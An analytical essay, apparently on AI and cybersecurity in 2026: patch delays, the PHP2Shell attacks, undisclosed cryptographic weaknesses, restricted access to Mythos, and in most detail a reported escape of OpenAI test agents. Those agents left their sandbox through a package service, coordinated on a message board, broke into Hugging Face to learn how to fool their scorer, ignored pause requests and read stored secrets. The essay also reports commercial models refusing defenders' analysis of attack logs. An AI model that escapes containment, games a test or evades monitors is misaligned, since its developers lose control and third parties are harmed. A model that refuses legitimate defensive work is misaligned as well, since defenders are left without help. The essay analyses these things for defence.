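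Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Downloads didn't rise to match either. If coding and the rest of the work on a release happen one after the other, these figures would fit a team that used to spend about 36 percent of its time on coding. Making coding 2.8 times as fast cuts the total time to 77 percent of what it was, so the team can release 1.3 times as much. Even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 percent. This is a rough calculation, because 180 percent is the top of a range and some of the extra code may never have been meant for release.

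Security patches may differ from ordinary software because developers can drop other work for an urgent patch. But AI also gives developers many more flaws to fix. According to Garrity's summary of research by the security company VulnCheck, 1,611 AI-discovered findings had a 90-day disclosure deadline, and developers had released only 27 patches by July 21, 2026.

### How long organizations take to install patches

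According to CyberScoop, the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organizations. In 2025 these organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes more than a billion records that the security company Qualys contributed to the same report, each for a flaw on a particular system. In these records, the median time from detection to repair was unchanged at 9 days. The two medians probably measure different things. An organization with 100 affected computers may fix half of them in 9 days, but it hasn't fully patched the flaw until it fixes the last one, and an attacker may need only one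 unpatched computer to get in.

Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35 percent of the affected systems in Qualys's data were still open to attack, up from 27 percent the year before. About 9 percent remained open with no sign of a repair. Abbasi attributes this to the amount of work. The number of cases to fix grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and the number still open after four weeks grew from 31 million to 184 million.

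Verizon suggested that these data might reveal a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process can go if people must approve each step. Abbasi agrees and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells. The figures don't quite support a fixed limit, though. The 31 million cases left open at the start were about 45 percent of that year's total. That share fell to 27 percent by 2024, then rose to 35 percent. Defenders repaired about nine times as many cases within four weeks in 2025 as they had at the start, although part of that growth may reflect more machines under Qualys's monitoring. Defenders can evidently get faster, but in 2025 the total number of cases grew faster than the number they repaired.

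AI may make this worse even if it doesn't help attackers. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of newly published flaws rose 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Every flaw that defenders find and fix gives the owners of the affected machines another patch to install. Saturation therefore protects those owners only if they install the patches. Otherwise, the search can produce a public list of flaws that many owners haven't fixed.

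Slow patching was dangerous long before AI agents. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and the WannaCry worm exploited the flaw 59 days later, disrupting 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. Ezra and Zhang also cite figures from the security company Mandiant showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. By 2025, attacks came 7 days before disclosure on average. Most of that decline happened before attackers had capable AI agents. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attributed the recent rise in break-ins through software flaws more to slow patching than to AI, though they expected new models to add to the problem.

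### Attacks before the fix was out

Even installing fixes instantly can't protect anyone before a fix exists. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use, released fixes for two critical flaws together called PHP2Shell. Amazon, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), reported that its decoy servers had recorded an attempt to use the flaws on October 17. The developers had kept the flaws secret until the release, and Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of them. More attempts, apparently by several different attackers, began about 12 hours before the release.

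Amazon also said it was unclear whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real website, and its account doesn't establish that the attackers used AI. But Moses argued that AI makes it cheaper to turn a patch or an advisory into a working attack. Ezra and Zhang quote Moses's conclusion that a rule allowing 7 or 30 days for patching "assumes a delay that no longer exists."

While they waited for the fix, some website owners took their sites offline and others turned off the vulnerable feature. Once the fix was released, the hosting company DreamHost installed it across its whole network, so its customers were protected without having to do anything. Installing fixes centrally can cut installation time from weeks to hours, and it doesn't require a better AI model.

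The disaster many experts expected didn't come in the first week. By October 26, researchers at the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had counted more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread success. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys the researcher had set up to favor attackers. Busy servers were harder to break into. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said the entire industry had been spending its AI budgets on the flaws for almost a week without producing an attack that worked reliably on websites in general.

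So a large amount of AI labor doesn't make every attack easy. But the difficulty may have delayed attacks rather than prevented them. The head of the security company Trail of Bits said the company had privately built an attack that worked against standard configurations under realistic conditions. Tsai later added a report from the company Dream Research, which had found traces of an AI-assisted campaign that took over 25 servers by combining PHP2Shell with a second flaw. Owners who patched in that first week were lucky to have the time, since PaperCut's customers had only four days between the advisory and the first break-in.

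### Evidence for a smaller effect

VulnCheck's data give some reason to doubt that AI had transformed attacks by the middle of 2026. Garrity collected 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI and looked for evidence that attackers had used them. There was evidence for only 14, or 1.3 percent. The rate for all flaws in the first half of the year was about the same, 1.4 percent, so a flaw found with AI doesn't seem especially likely to lead to an attack.

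However, the figure is of little use for judging attacks like the one on PaperCut. It measures how often attackers use flaws that AI helped to find, whereas the PaperCut agents turned flaws that were already public into working attacks. A count of flaws also doesn't measure damage, since two flaws were enough for attacks on 395 organizations.

Garrity also found that attackers began using roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same number as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. If AI agents had made it easy for everyone to turn a new flaw into an attack, this number should have risen, especially with so many more flaws to choose from. Attackers may already have had as many flaws as they could use, and may have been limited less by analyzing them than by finding worthwhile victims and getting paid. AI can take over some of the work of finding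 victims and getting paid too, as the PaperCut campaign showed two months after Garrity's data end.

VulnCheck's median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Mandiant's figures are much lower because it counts different incidents and uses an average instead of a median. An 80-day median would leave most organizations enough time to patch, but they can't know in advance which flaws attackers will use in the first week. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 23 percent of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29 percent in 2025.

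CISA has responded by telling US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. An organization that met that deadline after PaperCut's advisory would have been safe by August 30, a day before the first break-in. The directive doesn't bind schools, which were the largest group of victims and often have few people to install fixes in the last week of August.

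## Security flaws that AI laboratories found before attackers

The PaperCut attacker moved faster than the defenders. In two other cases in 2026, AI companies found serious weaknesses, apparently before attackers did, and told selected defenders first. These cases are the best evidence that defenders can gain an advantage by acting first.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had made the discoveries separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

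A weakness in a cryptographic method is harder to repair than a mistake in one program. Encryption and digital signatures depend on problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. The widely used RSA method, for example, is safe only as long as nobody can work out which two large prime numbers multiply to give a known product. If an attacker finds a shortcut, every program that uses the method is exposed, even if its developers made no mistakes, and the owners have to replace the method.

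Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government first and consulted it about what to make public and when. They didn't name the affected methods, and they are withholding their techniques and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

The first public warning came on December 2 from the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets security rules for the most sensitive US government networks. It told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA and two other agencies added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its guidance, the NSA lists several common cryptographic methods that operators should remove, but doesn't claim that anyone has broken them. It suggests longer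 RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet.

Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed and warned more bluntly that people should assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method. He may have been being cautious rather than describing the discovery, because RSA can't be completely broken if longer RSA keys are a useful stopgap.

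Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must switch by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional".

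Defenders were fortunate to have a tested replacement already, without which a few months' warning would have been much less useful. Cryptographers had spent years developing post-quantum standards to resist future quantum computers. The mathematics behind these standards doesn't share the newly found weaknesses, so switching to them protects against both threats. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but they moved the deadline to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems, because AI is advancing quickly and laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

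Laboratories don't always need to keep the flaws they find secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them put defenders at little risk.

### Restricted access to Mythos Preview

The models behind the cryptographic discoveries were withheld from the public for security reasons, as an earlier Anthropic model had been. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic shared it only with selected organizations, under a program called Project Glasswing, reasoning that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

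Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

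The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. Published records also suggest a large effect. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026), a count for Epoch AI, found that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

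Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned this software itself and keeps a public tally of vulnerability candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports the tally as of November 2.

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws the model reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
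| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for the same 5,087 flaws. The difference probably comes from how Anthropic counts fixes, since some developers fix flaws without announcing it. By either count, developers had fixed fewer than one in eight of the flaws.

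In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same figures, pointed out that the tally leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The tally therefore measures the part of the program that depends on volunteers, but not the whole program.

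People are the bottleneck at several stages. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000. Some volunteers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

Companies that own their code fixed flaws faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code without reporting flaws to outside volunteers and waiting for them to act. A better model helped defenders find thousands of flaws before attackers did, but how much this protected them depended on who could fix the flaws.

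### When a head start is long enough

Let H be the time until someone hostile has the same capability, and R the time defenders need to fix or replace what is exposed. The period of danger is then

R − H

or zero if the result is negative. This lead works differently from the lead in efficiency in the discussion of *AI 2027*, where being six months behind meant having a few times fewer copies. An attacker whose model can't find a flaw at all may gain nothing from running more copies of it.

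In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The head start ends when attackers can use such a model freely, which may not happen as soon as a second company has one. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September, it initially limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An open-weight release would end the head start permanently, because the developer couldn't take the model back.

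R is far too long for the open-source flaws at the present pace. Developers fixed 629 in the nearly eight months after April 7, or about 80 a month, and 4,458 remain. At that rate, fixing the rest would take more than four and a half years. To finish by June 2027, developers would have to fix about 740 a month, nine times the average so far.

Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by some months, though the lag may be different for finding flaws than for general tests. If an open-weight model comparable to Mythos appeared six months after the end of Anthropic's range, developers would have until about December 2027 and would need to fix some 370 flaws a month, still more than four times the average. They may well speed up, since many of the reports are recent and AI can help write patches, but the scans also keep finding more flaws.

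The prospects for cryptography depend on who is switching. Nobody outside the two companies and a few governments can estimate how hard it would be to repeat the discoveries, so the next table uses three values of H, counted from December 2026.

| Switch complete | Others catch up in 6 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, by June 2027 | Exposed for 1 month | Safe | Safe |
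| Britain's highest-priority systems, by the end of 2030 | Exposed for 43 months | Exposed for 37 months | Exposed for 25 months |

The dates are deadlines, and many organizations will finish sooner. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. But some systems have even later deadlines, such as the last of those at US agencies, which a presidential order gives until 2035 to switch.

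Defenders need a longer head start for encrypted messages than the table suggests. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can, and switching to a new encryption method doesn't protect the copies they already have. If a hospital sends a medical record the day before it switches, and the record has to stay secret for ten years, the old method has to remain unbroken for those ten years. Signatures are easier to protect because once a device stops accepting the old method, an attacker gains nothing by using that method to forge signatures for the device.

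### Rediscovery, theft and hints

Other people may find the same weaknesses on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs separately, but their statement doesn't establish whether they found the same ones. If they did, two teams needed only months to find them, and a third could do the same. If not, there may be more to find.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries like these will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She therefore supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing legitimate research, because adversaries would continue theirs.

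Goldwasser is probably right that the secret can't last forever, because a mathematical idea needs no rare materials and a person can memorize it. But slower research might delay adversaries, particularly those who copy or steal from the leading laboratories, and even a one-year delay would be valuable during a switch. The stronger argument for continuing the research is that without it, defenders wouldn't have known to hurry.

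People who find a software flaw have usually given developers 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw. If others rediscovered one in twenty of the 4,458 unfixed flaws within a year, about 220 would be at risk, compared with about 2,200 if AI raised that share to one in two.

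A shorter deadline puts more pressure on developers without giving them more staff. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, which would fit within a 30-day deadline. But by then developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and the average presumably covers only those 75. Publishing details of an unfixed flaw after 30 days would help any attacker who hadn't found it.

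Defenders could suddenly lose their head start if an attacker stole the list of unfixed flaws or the model itself. A thief could use the list without having a good model, and could use the model to find new flaws as well. Sharing access with more defenders increases the risk of theft. If each partner had a 0.5 percent chance per year (an invented figure) of letting an attacker use the model, the chance that at least one did so in a year would be about 22 percent with 50 partners and about 63 percent with 200. This increase explains why Anthropic sets security requirements for its partners. Anthropic also expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced tools, and secrecy would be impossible with that many users.

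An attacker sometimes needs only a hint to find a security flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, shared a security fix for discussion. About ten minutes later, a website began receiving requests that tested for that kind of flaw (Willison, 2026). *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), a post relaying the report, quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that his own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. Someone who had heard only a rumor could therefore have used the flaw before the public patch.

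The ten-minute delay is weaker evidence than the agents' success, because automated programs probe websites all the time, so the timing could be partly a coincidence. Madhavapeddy is also an expert who knew there was something to find. Still, the result is plausible, because a hint reduces how much code an attacker has to search. Narrowing the search to a hundredth of the code saves as much computation as a hundredfold gain in inference efficiency, which would take nearly two years at 13-fold a year. Hints and cheaper inference also reinforce each other, since an attacker who can cheaply run many copies of a model can follow up every rumor, including the false ones.

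The cryptography warnings also give rival researchers a hint, because governments can't persuade millions of organizations to replace their encryption without admitting that something is wrong with it. Rivals now know that AI can find weaknesses in current methods and that the new standards don't share them. They may spend far more on looking for those weaknesses than they would have if they only suspected there were any. By withholding the methods and dates, the companies limit what else others can learn.

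A head start over outsiders does not protect defenders against the AI that made the discovery. If one of the unreleased models behind the cryptographic findings escaped its developer's control, H would be zero, because the model might already have the results and could otherwise find them again. It would also need little computing power, because the computationally intensive search would be over. Only repairs that defenders had already finished would protect them.

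### Who is left out

Anthropic gave priority to organizations whose failure would harm the most people, which is a sensible way to use limited access and also protects many outsiders who use the same software. But according to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy noted that small-scale maintainers had no access to the most advanced models and asked Project Glasswing to let the OCaml team in. Meanwhile, Madhavapeddy was using an ordinary version of Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which attackers could also use.

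Anthropic widened access in October. It reorganized its programs into three levels (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*) and began offering free, regular scans by its strongest models to open-source projects that sign up. VulnCheck objects that this service leaves volunteers to check the results. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program in which Mythos had earlier found little new, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Free scans are therefore most useful to projects that have people to check the results.

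The cryptography disclosures created a similar divide. The US and British governments and at least one large internet company received confidential briefings, while everyone else learned only that they should switch from the old methods. This makes little difference to most people, because reputable online services and devices with automatic updates will switch for them. But an organization that runs its own old equipment has to find every place where it uses the old methods and pay for replacements, without knowing which replacements are most urgent.

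## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

A developer's head start over attackers gives no protection against the developer's own model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI learned of their part in the attack a week after it was over. Although the agents were only trying to pass a test, they count as rogue AI because they acted against their developer's wishes and outside its control while running on the defenders' own computers.

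### How the agents got out

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit that vulnerability to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most its models could do. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, carried out most of the attack. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

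Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, agents found flaws in the service, used it to get online, and left messages for each other in its folders.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
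| --- | --- |
| May 26 | Agents in training runs reach the internet through the service |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the test, and they let it continue |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over the service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a rebuilt service |
| July 8 | Agents get back online and start a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents extract secrets from a Hugging Face server and later run their own commands |
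| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to stop the test |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The three spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files.

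The agents got in by using flaws in Hugging Face's software and login details that its users had accidentally exposed on the internet. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours after the first command, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. They also copied some private data and four private collections of source code, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public.

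Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 7,677 of them on July 11. The record includes some preparations outside Hugging Face's systems and omits actions the company couldn't recover, so it gives only a rough idea of the agents' pace.

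### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This differs slightly from The Decoder's report that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their tasks. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without using the vulnerability, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got it.

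OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken almost no AI labor and might have prevented much of the trouble.

The agents were trying to get a better score, so their behavior is poor evidence of how an AI seeking lasting power would act. Their reasoning shows that many recognized the attack as unauthorized and joined anyway, partly because they generally tended to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

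The missing safeguards also make the incident a poor guide to how AI products behave. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell, with the largest drop more than 100-fold. But developers run their newest models internally first, often with fewer safeguards, and a rogue AI with abilities nobody else has would probably emerge during that internal use.

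TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions other incidents in which Anthropic's agents got out of a test environment and hacked three organizations, and an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June. These cases make it less likely that the Hugging Face attack was a freak accident, but they don't show how often agents escape, because some escapes may go unnoticed.

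### Two sides on the same computers

In the invented example at the start, the defenders had a million chips and the rogue AI had a thousand. At OpenAI, both sides used the same stock. Suppose a company has computing power C, spends a share m of it on monitoring its agents, and unknowingly spends a share r on agents that have gone rogue. If every copy costs k to run, the ratio of monitoring copies to rogue copies is

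(mC / k) / (rC / k) = m / r

A tenfold gain in inference efficiency would have increased both sides equally and left this ratio unchanged, as the symmetry argument predicts. But C also drops out of the ratio, so OpenAI's enormous hardware advantage over outside attackers gave it no advantage over its own agents. Only the share of its hardware that it used for monitoring mattered, and for these tests that share was so close to zero that a tenfold efficiency gain would not have helped. OpenAI already used AI to check its models' written reasoning, but mainly for the coding agents its staff used and not for research runs.

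The rogue share can also grow when inference gets cheaper. Developers may well use the savings to let each agent reason for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, because they kept looking for a way around an impossible task instead of giving up.

In a hypothetical example, 5 percent of agents go rogue at first. Inference then becomes ten times as efficient, and the developer gives every agent ten times as much reasoning. If this raises the rogue share to 10 percent, there are twice as many rogue agents, each doing ten times as much work. Rogue labor has grown 20-fold, while a monitor with the same share of computing power as before can do only ten times as much. The evidence that more reasoning raises the rogue share comes from one test with many impossible tasks, so the effect may be much weaker elsewhere. Still, the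 symmetry argument assumes that hardware limits the number of rogue copies, and here that number depended partly on how the developer used its hardware.

The agents' large numbers helped them in ways that a ratio doesn't capture. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the message board let them pool work and computing power from separate tests. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, handed out hundreds of assignments.

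The agents also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause, and crashed their own machines. Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine how much the cooperation helped overall. During the period they studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. The incident supports the idea that a thousand copies can do things one can't, but it doesn't show what ten thousand could have done.

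OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to research runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a 20% compute overhead. If OpenAI keeps that share fixed, as Barak recommends, monitoring will grow with the agents as inference gets cheaper. But OpenAI will also be more tempted to cut monitoring as rivals use their own gains to train faster. The monitors are also AI models, and they help only if they report what they find.

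### When the defenders' AI refuses to help

Hugging Face was in a weaker position than OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI's hardware, and most of them used a model that nobody outside the company could use. Hugging Face still detected them and shut them out before anyone at OpenAI knew what was happening.

AI helped detect the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to pick real warning signs out of the daily noise in its security records. Several such signs together revealed the break-in. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

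People were probably the slower part of the response. July 11 was a Saturday, and the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over the weekend. About 46 hours passed between their first command on a server and the last action in the recovered record, on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend slowed the response, although the company doesn't say so directly.

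To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but they refused because the analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the days it would normally have taken.

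The symmetry argument counts the AI labor that each side can pay for, but defenders also need permission to use it. Let a be the share of the necessary requests that a model will carry out. The useful number of copies is then

n = a × fC / k

If a is zero, no reduction in k makes any difference. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 copies of a commercial model that refuses 95 percent of its requests, or 200 copies of an open-weight model that refuses none. The commercial model does the work of 50 copies, so the open-weight model is the better choice by four to one. A tenfold efficiency gain for both models raises these numbers to 500 and 2,000, and the refusals still waste 95 percent of the commercial model's labor. (The numbers are invented, and refusing one essential request could stop an investigation altogether.)

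OpenAI's agents didn't have this problem because OpenAI had switched off their safeguards for the test. Hugging Face pointed out the imbalance before it knew whose agents they were, noting that no usage policy was restraining the attacker, whether it had jailbroken a commercial model or used an open-weight one.

This isn't enough to show that refusals do more harm than good. Refusals also stop some attackers, and those who give up leave no incident report. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. Running the model in-house also means that stolen passwords in the attack records aren't sent outside the company.

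An AI company can follow this advice more easily than a school with a PaperCut server. One reader of the disclosure asked whether smaller organizations could manage it without expensive servers, and another answered that GLM-5.2 would run on four desktop machines built for AI. Cheaper inference helps defenders here because it lets organizations with little hardware run a stronger model each year. AI companies could also approve defenders for fuller access in advance, but an organization that hasn't applied before an attack may have to wait for approval during it.

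By contrast, OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues free use of GPT-5.6 Sol with higher rate limits than usual, and they used about $400,000 worth in six days. Even so, they warned that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the same amount of analysis would cost about $31,000 a year later. Few victims of an attack could spend $400,000 on reading transcripts, so a price cut of this size might help defenders more than it helps attackers, who in this case weren't paying for their computing power.

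### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were getting online. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board, and decided the test could continue. By July 5, agents had taken control of the service and overloaded it. OpenAI rebuilt it and fixed the flaws it knew about, but agents found another way online about a day after the tests resumed.

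The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other people in the company had seen it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. More AI labor would have done little about this failure, because the company already had the information and the right people either didn't receive it or didn't understand it.

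According to OpenAI, its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the break-in and didn't prevent it, because the people who received it let the test continue.

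### Switching the agents off

Defenders who own the hardware a rogue AI runs on can switch it off, and no attacker can counter that by running more copies. In the arithmetic of the symmetry argument, this sets the rogue AI's computing power to zero, so inference efficiency no longer matters.

From July 11 to July 20, OpenAI could have shut down the agents at any time but didn't know they were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face discovered that it was under attack and could lock the agents out, but it couldn't stop them from running. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

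On July 19, agents set off an alert by trying to take over more of OpenAI's own systems. Staff began to stop the tests five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Some of the agents ran on another unreleased model and used keys that earlier agents had left behind, so stopping one group of agents doesn't remove what they have stored for the next.

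Finding every copy took even longer, which suggests that even the owner of the hardware may not know everything running on it. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found one more version and stopped it.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. According to TechSpot, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold. Under a new rule, according to Fortune (2026), monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying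 behavior, and staff must pause the run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

The new procedure was soon tested in a real incident. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters and contacted a public chatbot. An alert went out within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In a report quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had based its safety plan on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. It paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it could confirm that the gap was closed and test its defenses further.

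By November, OpenAI could stop its models faster. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring finds a model has reached the internet.

The pace of the Hugging Face attack suggests how much AI agents could do during these delays. The recovered record shows an average of about 320 actions an hour on July 11. The last column assumes that cheaper inference lets ten times as many agents work at the same speed.

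| Delay | Length | Actions at the July 11 pace | Actions with ten times as many agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
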